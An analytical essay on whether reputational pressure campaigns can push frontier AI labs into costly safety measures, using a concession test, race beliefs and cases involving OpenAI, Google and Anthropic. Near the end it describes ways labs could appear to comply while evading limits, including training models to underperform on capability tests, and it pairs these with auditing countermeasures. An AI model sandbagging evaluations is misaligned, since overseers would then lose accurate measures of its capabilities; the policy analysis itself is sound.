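# Winner-take-all payoffs, race beliefs and the limits of reputational pressure on AI labs

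## Why pressure that moves consumer brands may fail on an AI lab

A pressure campaign is an organised attempt to make a company change a practice by leaving the company worse off if it doesn't. Advocacy groups have run such campaigns against clothing brands over sweatshop labour, banks over oil pipelines and food companies over the treatment of farm animals. Since at least 2023, some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have wanted to use the same method on the companies that build it. Whether it can work on them depends largely on how much a company would lose by refusing a demand compared with agreeing to it.

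### How a campaign makes refusal expensive

Brayden King, who studies activism at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, told Kellogg Insight that activists have influence mainly because they threaten the reputations of the companies they target. Reputational leverage is the power to change a company's decision by damaging, or offering to repair, its standing with customers, staff, partners and officials.

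Woods (2019), in *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, interviewed campaigners from 21 organisations and examined 60 of their campaigns. Nineteen of the 21 said they would rather talk to a company before going public. When talks fail, campaigners usually begin with reports, petitions and mass emails, then move to leaflets and advertising, then protests, then blockades if they are willing to risk arrest, and finally lawsuits and lobbying for new laws. They save the heavier tactics because companies seldom give in early, and a group that uses its strongest tactics first has nothing left to threaten. Campaigners also regularly publicise broken promises. For example, *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026), by the animal welfare group The Humane League, lists food companies that have missed the deadlines on their pledges.

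The campaigners Woods interviewed also adapt their tactics to the company. They thought reputational damage works best on companies that sell themselves as decent, such as Ben & Jerry's or Trader Joe's. Against ExxonMobil or Philip Morris, they target revenue or ask governments to step in, because bad press alone does little. One of them contrasted Gap, which had marketed itself as the most ethical fast-fashion chain, with Walmart, whose shoppers come for other reasons. These are campaigners' impressions of their opponents, and most companies fall somewhere in between, but the same bad press clearly hurts some firms much more than others.

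### The concession test

Harris (2023), in *Corporate campaigns work*, a post on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, urged people in AI safety to learn from the farm-animal campaigns. One of the first replies came from Tyler Johnston, who had recently left corporate campaigning at The Humane League to explore the same idea, and who had a doubt about it. His time on animal campaigns had persuaded him that a company's answer follows, in most cases, from a simple financial comparison. The company gives in if

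*expected cost of withstanding the campaign ≥ expected cost of complying with the demand*

and otherwise it holds out. This rule is the concession test.

People inside the company forecast both sides of the inequality, so a campaign can win before it harms its target if managers believe the threat. According to an EA Forum overview of farm-animal campaigns, most companies agree without a public fight. The left-hand side includes only the losses that conceding would prevent. A campaign can therefore do real damage and still fail if the customers who have left will stay away whatever the company does next.

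For a company that buys eggs, the cost of complying is small and has a ceiling. Switching to eggs from uncaged hens takes a few weeks or months, by Johnston's estimate, and adds a low double-digit percentage to the price of one ingredient. A restaurant chain with a $5 million egg bill and a 20% premium would pay $1 million more a year, and it can work that out before it answers the campaigners. The change is harder for farmers. US producers interviewed for *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production* (Caputo, Staples and colleagues, 2023) said that cage-free housing needs at least twice the capital, and several put construction at two to three years. But the campaigners direct their demand at buyers, who have mostly kept their pledges. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that 92% of pledges due by the end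 of 2024 had been fulfilled, by the campaigners' own count.

Johnston doubted that AI companies face anything so modest. Falling even slightly behind in a race for so powerful a technology might cost a company a sum that nobody can cap. His example was Google, which held more than 90% of web search and still, in his telling, went into "code red" when Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing. If leading in AI is worth as much as the companies seem to believe, a campaign "would need to cause a ridiculous amount of financial risk" to win meaningful safeguards. He suspected that something similar explains why years of bad publicity have done so little to slow the oil industry. The worry applies only to safeguards that cost a lot, as he noted, since friendly persuasion ought to be enough for cheap ones. (He later grew less sure of the conclusion, because a race makes small disruptions more expensive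 too.)

It is more useful to read Johnston as saying that the loss from slowing down is very large and hard to cap than that it is literally unbounded. If it were unbounded, no pressure could match it, and a lab would refuse every demand that slowed it by even an afternoon. How much of the loss a lab risks depends on the demand. Publishing the results of a safety test it has already run takes almost no time, while stopping the training of new models for six months as competitors carry on could lose it the lead. The concession test can give opposite results for these two demands at the same company in the same week, so a general verdict that "pressure works" or "pressure fails" on AI labs is not worth much.

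### A large prize and a race belief

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the most capable level. They may be competing to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

How much a delay matters depends on how the payoff is divided. In an ordinary market, a company that launches a product a month late loses roughly a month of sales. A winner-take-all payoff goes wholly or mostly to whoever arrives first, so a small difference in speed can decide who gets a large sum. With patents, for example, an inventor who files a day after a rival may get nothing for years of work. People disagree about whether transformative AI would pay out this way. But the concession test depends on what the lab itself expects, and a lab that expects a winner-take-all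 payoff will expect to lose a lot by accepting any demand that slows it down.

*Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Turner and De Fazio, describes an academic theory similar to Johnston's rule. Joseph Luders, studying the US civil rights movement, separated the costs a movement imposes on its target from the costs of granting the movement's demands, and predicted a different response for each combination.

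| | Granting the demand is cheap | Granting the demand is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **The movement imposes low costs** | Conformer: goes along with local custom | Resister: holds firm |
| **The movement imposes high costs** | Accommodator: gives in | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A frontier lab facing a demand to slow down is in the right-hand column. More pressure moves it from the top cell to the bottom one, where Luders's scheme predicts token concessions rather than the change demanded. This is less hopeful than Johnston's inequality, under which enough pressure always succeeds eventually. A campaigner who wants a lab to accommodate may have to reduce what the lab would lose by agreeing, as well as increase what it would lose by refusing.

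Turner and De Fazio applied the scheme to Northern Ireland in 1968, where civil rights marchers wanted fair access to public housing and equal votes in local elections. London was threatening to cut off money and impose the voting reform itself, while the Northern Irish cabinet feared that its loyalist supporters would revolt if it gave way. Because resisting and conceding both carried serious risks, the cabinet vacillated, as the scheme predicted. It restricted marches and offered reforms that left out equal voting.

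William Craig, the home affairs minister, was the exception. He faced much the same pressures as his colleagues but resisted throughout, lost his post for it, and went on opposing the movement long afterwards. Turner and De Fazio think his convictions mattered more to him than the consequences of resisting, though they allow that he may also have been seeking power outside the government, where his hard line won him a following. One politician with mixed motives is weak evidence about anyone else. Still, the same kind of resistance is a serious possibility at frontier labs, because some of the people who run them may also have a conviction that inclines them to refuse.

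That conviction, the race belief, is that transformative AI will be built soon whatever one lab does, and that the outcome is better if one's own lab leads. For someone who holds it, complying with a demand to slow down is wrong as well as costly, because the technology would arrive at about the same time anyway, under the control of a less trustworthy competitor. A lab leader who thinks that staying ahead protects the world can accept angry customers and hostile newspapers as a consequence of doing the right thing.

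The prize and the race belief both push a lab towards refusal, and they can be hard to tell apart in public statements. Suppose someone offered to repay a lab every dollar it would lose by pausing for six months. A lab held back only by the prize would accept, but one whose leaders sincerely held the race belief would decline, because the payment would not stop a competitor from getting there first. Enough pressure should therefore move the first lab. It might have little effect on the second, where the same effort might be better used to challenge the belief itself. The belief supports refusing on principle only if one lab's restraint would not delay the technology and the lab is safer than its nearest competitor.

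A common rule that limits every competing lab at once would ease both problems, because a lab that slows down alongside its competitors does not give them the lead. Food retailers face a milder version of this problem. An egg producer told Caputo and colleagues that retailers who stopped selling caged eggs had seen their egg sales fall significantly, and Caputo and colleagues concluded that no retailer gains by moving first in a state without a cage-free law. The big US chains appeared instead to have settled on a shared, fairly soft deadline of January 2026. The sums at stake in an AI race could be much larger, but a company that complies alone is at the same kind of disadvantage.

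### Where the test is weak

Johnston called his rule an oversimplification based on experience and speculation, not statistical analysis. Many people in companies act for reasons other than profit, including plain decency. Their motives can help a campaign as easily as hurt it. A manager may grant a demand that would be more profitable to refuse, or may, like Craig, refuse one despite great personal loss. Also, particular people make the decision, and a cost to the company's shareholders may barely affect them.

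The costs and benefits are also hard to estimate. A campaign's cost to a company depends on how bad publicity, unhappy staff, nervous business partners and the prospect of regulation will affect revenue years later, which nobody can forecast with much confidence. The benefits of complying, such as good publicity, are just as hard to measure. These errors probably don't matter much to a company that buys eggs, because the cost of complying is known and fairly small. But a frontier lab has to guess both the cost of the campaign and the cost of complying, and the two guesses may be wrong by very different amounts.

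Conceding may also invite more demands. Johnston mentioned the fear, among companies, of becoming known as an easy target, and a company that expects a second demand to follow the first will add the second to the price of saying yes. The best evidence on this is mixed. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that those facing more boycotts and shareholder proposals were likelier to adopt defensive measures, such as a social responsibility report or a board committee on the subject. Companies that adopted these measures then became more receptive to activists than closely matched companies that had not, and the difference was still visible four years later. So defending itself against one campaign can soften a company for the next. On the other hand, the most resistant companies in the sample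 attracted the most boycotts and proposals, which is hard to square with the idea that giving in is what draws fire. (They were also bigger and more often in the news than the receptive ones, and that may be the whole explanation.)

Campaigners have some control over this. Johnston argued in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that a group which answers a partial concession with fresh attacks teaches the company that it will be punished for making progress. Mercy For Animals publicly commended the fried-chicken chain Popeyes for a commitment on chicken welfare that almost certainly fell short of what the group wanted. Such praise makes it believable that the damage will stop once the company complies, and without that belief the left-hand side of the concession test falls to zero.

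The test also measures only one point in time, and companies can change their minds slowly. Nike resisted complaints about sweatshops for years before protests at more than 40 universities helped to change its position, and it adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999. McDonnell and colleagues treat Nike as an example of how repeated challenges can gradually make a hostile company more receptive. A lab whose leaders expect transformative AI within a few years has less reason to fear a slow loss of reputation, because they may expect the race to end before that loss does much harm.

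### What has to be estimated

Applying the test to a frontier lab takes five estimates, and rough ones are often enough. The first is how many months the demand would delay the lab. The second is the lab's stake, the total value it expects from the race, including its chance of the prize. The third is the share of that stake the lab loses by arriving one month later than its rivals, before counting any reduction in risk. For a short delay, multiplying these three gives a first figure for what the lab would lose by complying. The lab may want to subtract something from that figure if going slower lowers the hazard, which is the rate at which an AI catastrophe may occur, added up over the months of development. The fourth estimate is what the lab's leaders believe about the race and how firmly, since a strong race belief can lead them to refuse even when complying would make financial sense.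 The fifth is the loss the pressure itself would cause, in the same unit as the prize.

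## Work out what the demand would cost the lab in time

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to gain time for work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress, and thinks the model behind the estimate slightly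 understates the effect.

One training run has to wait six weeks, but Anthropic would reach the capabilities that matter most in the race only two or three days later, because its research goes on in the meantime and the run can use whatever the researchers learn before January. The concession test should use the delay in reaching those capabilities.

### From a delay to lost position

A rough conversion is

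*position lost ≈ length of the wait × share of progress that stops × number of times it applies − time rivals lose to the same demand*

In Lifland's estimate, Anthropic waits once, for 42 days, and its rivals lose no time. A loss of two or three days therefore means that only about 5 to 7% of Anthropic's progress stops during the wait. The estimate covers only the postponed run. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to safety work. Their move could slow Anthropic more than the postponement does if they stay away for long.

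How often a lab has to wait matters a great deal. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Lifland expects that doing this throughout takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. So the 14-day wait could delay the lab roughly five to fourteen times as much as the six-week one. Amodei suggested that a law could set the wait at 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. But a law would make every US lab wait, so the lab would avoid most of the loss of position. All these figures are medians of wide ranges from a single model, and I trust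 the comparison between them more than any one of them.

It also matters whether the demand delays a release or stops research. A lab that withholds a finished model from customers loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model. If the lab stops research, it falls behind in the race for transformative AI, where any winner-take-all payoff would be. Lost sales can slow research too, because revenue pays for computers, but that effect is slower and harder to estimate.

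A lab with a small lead can lose less time before it falls behind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expected Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it could give up. If that is right, a six-week delay would put the company behind, while a delay of two or three days would not.

### A scale of demands

| What the demand affects | Example | Rough delay |
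|---|---|---|
| Wording and contracts | OpenAI lets former staff criticise it (2024) | None |
| Publishing safety information | Google publishes a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Days |
| Outside testing before release | Independent evaluators examine a model before customers get it | Weeks |
| Withholding a finished model | Anthropic keeps its Mythos models off general sale (February to June 2026) | Months |
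| Slowing capability research alone | A lab stops training more capable models while its rivals continue | Open-ended |

OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract belongs in the first row. So does Anthropic's agreement in June 2026, after a backlash, to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The details of a demand can move it up or down a row. For example, publishing safety information takes days only if the lab has already run the tests. If it hasn't, it has to run them first.

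The delay from outside testing depends on when the testers start. Suppose they need four weeks with a model and the lab's own tests take three. If both groups test at the same time, the release slips by one week. If the outside testers have to wait for the lab to finish, it slips by four. Regular inspections may not delay a release at all. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, a schedule that need not follow product launches. The continuous access that Anthropic promised to evaluators in September 2026 may not delay releases either.

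Withholding a finished model sets a lab back much further. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but gave them only to a small group of cyber defence partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was answering a critic and had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Still, four months is a long time to keep a product off the market when rivals are a few months behind.

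A lab that slows its capability research by itself loses more the longer it holds back, and a demand to wait until the technology is safe sets no end date. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would leave labs about 5% of their computing power for capability research, with 70% going to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Another would bar labs from using any model for AI research until nine months after its training ended. Both are proposed as rules for all US labs, and a lab that adopted either by itself would give its rivals a large and growing advantage. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others stop related work too. Anthropic once committed to halting alone if its models outpaced its safety procedures, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, according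 to Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

### Three cheap concessions

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars (Piper's description is reproduced in Willison 2024, dated 17 May). Chief executive Sam Altman said on the 18th that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and staff questioned executives at a meeting on the 22nd. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that on the 23rd the company confirmed it had removed the wording from its standard exit contract and was releasing most former employees from the old terms. In a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From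 Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed.

That took six days, and no research had to stop. The concession was still real, because people who had left could now speak, and what they said might help later campaigns. But in a statement carried by Quartz, OpenAI made an exception for agreements that bound both sides. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an attempt by outsiders to establish who was free to talk, lists seven people who had publicly reported that the terms did not apply to them, at least four of whom had never signed. The release in May also had not settled what staff could tell the government. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to Altman about whistleblowers who had complained to the financial regulator that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were illegally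 restrictive.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro went less well for the critics. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety testing. In 2024 it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that included assessing a model's risks before deploying it and explaining what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played. A timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, compiled by an activist group that was campaigning against Google on the issue, gives the sequence:

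- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no report because the release is "experimental".
- **9 April:** Fortune publishes Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google does not answer the magazine's questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute took part in testing.
- **16 April:** Google publishes a safety report that doesn't mention outside testing.
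- **28 April:** Google adds a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them.

None of the technical reports that Google published by June named the testers either. On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company in an open letter of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted a timetable for safety reports on all future models and a clear statement about government testing (MLex, 2025, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*).

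The first report came a week after the Fortune article, but the article may not have caused it. Google released a "preview" version of the model on the same day and might have published a report with that version anyway. The added line about testers is harder to explain without the criticism. Google has since said it gave the model to the UK institute only after the public release. The critics therefore got a document, which takes days to produce, but not government testing before release, which might have taken weeks.

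Anthropic conceded in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of very serious harm. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic at first defended its proposals as "sensible policies", in a statement relayed in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

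Safety advocates were angry. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Among other things, the draft let evaluators certify themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said the draft was also stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. By 20 October, four days after the leak, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

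Anthropic's promise addressed only part of the criticism. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino committed to new language on state laws. He accepted that the risk thresholds probably needed another look, but he offered only further discussion of those and of the government's power to block models.

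Amodei went further on 30 November, writing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also called for testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, and for a government power to block internal training as well as releases. This meets much of the October criticism, though that criticism wasn't the only cause, since power in Washington was about to change hands. None of it slows Anthropic yet. A strict law could slow it considerably later, but would slow its rivals too.

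### Substituting appearance for substance

A lab under pressure can look for the easiest way to quieten its critics, which may not be what they asked for. Johnston described this problem in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, written while another group was attacking responsible scaling policies. These policies set out the safety measures a lab will take as its models become more dangerous. The group's advertisements quoted lab leaders admitting that AI could go catastrophically wrong.

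Johnston thought it was good that leaders said such things, and that an inadequate safety policy was better than none. He feared that punishing a lab for either could put an end to both. He compared the wider problem to specification gaming, in which an AI system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. Reputational pressure depends on what the public can see, so it can reward a lab for only appearing to improve.

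One reader disagreed, replying that the public ought to hear what lab leaders believe and would be right to ask why anyone who believed it was building the technology. Another saw almost no chance that the leaders would go quiet, because they would not want to leave the public debate to others. He also argued that belligerent activists in other movements had made moderate reforms easier to win. Johnston answered that radicals may help a cause in general without helping the particular reform they attack. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the belief that the change was meaningless, despite evidence that it nearly halved the hours hens spend suffering. The second reader then changed his mind about attacking small improvements. His prediction that leaders would keep speaking looks right so far about at least one of them, since Amodei published two essays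 in the autumn of 2026 on why AI development should slow down.

The possibility of a substitute raises the amount of pressure a campaign needs. Write the concession test as *P* ≥ *C*, where *P* is the cost of holding out and *C* the cost of complying in full. Now suppose a cheap act costing *c* would remove a share *q* of the pressure. A lab that chooses it loses *c* + (1 − *q*)*P*, so full compliance is the better choice only if

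*P* ≥ (*C* − *c*) / (1 − *q*)

Suppose outside testing would set a lab back four weeks in the race, while publishing a report would take almost no time and satisfy enough journalists and customers to remove 80% of the pressure. To get the testing, the campaign then has to threaten a loss as bad for the lab as a 20-week delay, instead of a four-week one. If the report removes only half the pressure, a loss equivalent to eight weeks is enough.

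Campaigners have some control over *q*, which rises when they declare victory after a partial concession. They can avoid this without punishing progress by saying from the start which act would end the campaign, then praising the report while they keep campaigning for the tests.

### How to recognise a substitute

If the concession falls in a row of the scale that takes the lab less time than the demand's row, the lab has probably substituted it for what critics asked for. OpenAI's critics asked for a change to contracts and got one, with exceptions, but Google's critics wanted testing before release and got a report afterward.

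Vague wording is another sign. "Third party external testers" could mean a government institute with weeks of access or a contractor with an afternoon. A lab making a real commitment to outside testing would specify who tests, when they get the model, how long they have and whether they can publish their findings. It would also commit to testing for the next model, which is why the British lawmakers were right to ask for a timetable. A promise such as Anthropic's to rewrite its bill can be checked against the next text the company gives Congress, especially the clauses it offered only to discuss.

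The conversion from the start of this section also applies to announcements about time. "Six weeks" may be a large sacrifice if the people and computers involved really do other work. To judge that, an outsider would want to know what the reassigned staff are doing, when they go back, and whether experiments for the next model have continued.

Substitution is hardest to spot when the demand is to slow research, because a lab can appear to comply while it carries on. *How to pace the US frontier* describes several ways to do this. A lab that had to spend most of its computing power on customers could pay one of them to generate training data and send it back. A lab facing a limit on capabilities could train its models to do badly on the tests. It could also call capability research safety research, and an outsider might struggle to tell, since much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project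 suggests auditors with inside access for the first two. For the third, it would make labs publish the code and results of their safety research, so any lab that hid capability work there would be funding research that all its competitors could use.

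## Estimate the prize as the lab sees it

The cost of a delay depends on the lab's stake, and the stake depends on how the lab expects the payoff to be divided:

*stake = p × W + (1 − p) × L*

Here *p* is the lab's chance of finishing first, *W* is what the lab will be worth if it does, and *L* is what it will be worth if it doesn't. In a winner-take-all race, *L* is zero; in a winner-take-most race, *L* is much smaller than *W* but still worth having.

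A larger expected payoff does not always give a lab more reason to hurry. Suppose a lab has a one-in-four chance of winning a $4 trillion prize. If losers get nothing, its expected payoff is $1 trillion, and each percentage point drop in its chance of winning costs it $40 billion, or 4% of that payoff. If a losing lab would still be worth $1 trillion, the expected payoff rises to $1.75 trillion, but the same drop costs $30 billion, or less than 2%.

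All of these should be the lab's own guesses, even if they are wrong, because its managers have to answer a demand years before anyone learns what the prize was worth, just as an oil company has to bid for a field before it drills. Share prices, spending and public statements give clues to what the managers expect, but none is a precise measure.

### Valuations, revenue and computing contracts

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at $2.01 trillion around midday and about $1.75 trillion at the close. Apple, the most valuable listed company, was worth $5.1 trillion. Investors in the IPO and a private sale alongside it paid about $119.5 billion at the offer price, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5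 Billion* (2026). Some reports give much lower valuations, such as the top figure of $1.02 trillion in The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), published nine days before the listing. The expected share price was only slightly lower then, so that figure probably leaves out some shares that the others count.

OpenAI, which is still private, was seeking a valuation above $1.4 trillion in October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, which cites Reuters. In early November it seems to have accepted a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

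These prices are about 25 times what either company currently takes in over a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion from July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is $68 billion a year at the same rate. OpenAI told Reuters in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. (Companies usually get such a figure by multiplying a recent month by twelve, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

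Investors are therefore paying mostly for growth that hasn't happened. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least five times today's rate. It would also need a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, of 40% to 50%.

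A company's valuation already allows for the chance that it will lose, so multiplying it by the odds of winning would count that risk twice. If investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion gave it a one-in-three chance in a winner-take-all race, they valued the prize itself at $4.5 trillion, a little less than Apple. That is far less than one would expect for control of a technology that could replace most human work. Investors must doubt either that the technology will do so soon or that its makers will keep the profits.

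The labs' spending may be a better guide to what they believe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, gives a total of more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, including about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. In an amended filing in early November, Anthropic put all its spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing power. The totals differ partly because they have different dates and probably also because they count different contracts.

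At its present rate of sales, Anthropic would need 13 years to take in $895 billion. Its managers must expect sales to grow many times over, or they would not have signed the contracts. Google and Microsoft, which both sell Anthropic computing power, were also among the technology companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in the offering, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, so the contracts partly reflect the suppliers' own confidence.

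Once a lab has signed spending commitments based on a forecast, it owes the money even if the forecast was wrong. About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due before September 2027, roughly a year's revenue at the current rate. The company can pay, since it has about $131 billion in hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But a long pause would be harder to afford, because the bills would keep coming while sales stalled. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital is a bet on speed and that the companies can't slow down because of it.

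Other labs also react to the spending. In the Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that belief in a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that the race is on. They are writing about the United States and China, but the same could happen between two companies. A lab that privately doubts the prize is enormous may still have to keep up with a competitor that believes it is.

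### Money and the fate of the world

Lab leaders describe the prize in grander terms than investors do. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years and wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also expected AI companies to profit so much that governments might tax them specially. In the video for investors before the listing, Amodei spoke of an "age of miracles". The founders' letter in the prospectus describes building AI as harnessing "cognition itself" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

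Such language helps sell shares, and Kahn called the January essay partly a long marketing message. But he did not think Amodei was insincere, and Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years.

These statements mix two prizes. The commercial prize is the money the lab's owners would make. The civilisational prize is a better future for everyone, with diseases cured, power held by decent people and humans still in control of their machines. A lab leader may care far more about the second, but only part of it depends on who wins. If a rival's AI would cure the same diseases a month later, the lab's defeat delays the cures by only a month. The civilisational prize gives a lab a strong reason to race only if its leaders hold the race belief.

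Anthropic's structure gives the second prize unusual weight. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. The law also requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' interests against its public mission. The co-founders also have a financial stake in Anthropic, but they have promised to give away 80% of it. A falling share price may therefore influence them less than it would most chief executives.

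### How a small lead could become decisive

The main reason to expect a winner-take-all race is that AI systems are doing more and more AI research. A lab with a better model can write code and run experiments faster, so it gets its next model sooner, and that model speeds up the work again. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

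In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to reach this point, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The warning fits with the contracts and Clark's forecast, but it doesn't prove on its own that Anthropic believes it, because companies warn investors about almost everything.

Self-improvement would increase the leading lab's advantage in capability, but not necessarily its lead in time. Two labs might follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable than the follower at any moment. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. In both cases, the follower reaches each level three months after the leader. To win for good, the leader has to use those three months to slow the follower down or shut it out.

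It might do so commercially. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the lab with the most customers spends the least on training per customer and has more money left to buy computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 160% of its revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu. But growth does not always bring costs down this way, and in the third quarter the company slipped back to an operating loss of $567 million after paying more for computing power at short notice. Economies of scale also do more to keep out small newcomers than to put one large company ahead of another. Several companies can afford contracts worth $100 billion, which suggests that a few large ones will survive rather than one.

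A leader might also win by force. An AI that was far better than any other at hacking or designing weapons could let its owner disable competitors or frighten them into stopping. Arbel and Tokson think this is the only way for a country to win the race permanently, and they doubt it would work against a nuclear power, since many of China's weapons aren't on any network an AI could attack. A company would find it even harder, because it has no army and answers to a government that does. When Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how well its Mythos model could find security flaws, this led the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Much of any strategic prize would probably go to the state.

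### Why the lead may not last

The lead in AI has changed often. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson note that the top labs now swap places on performance rankings almost every month.

A lab's knowledge also spreads to its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Knowing that the approach worked had been enough for competitors to know where to look. Labs can also use distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent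 accounts.

A few technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, have stayed in the same hands for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories, huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to pass on, whereas ideas in AI spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. This argument may underrate computing power, the part of AI that does resemble heavy industry. A lab with twice as much of it as its rivals could keep that advantage long after they had copied its methods.

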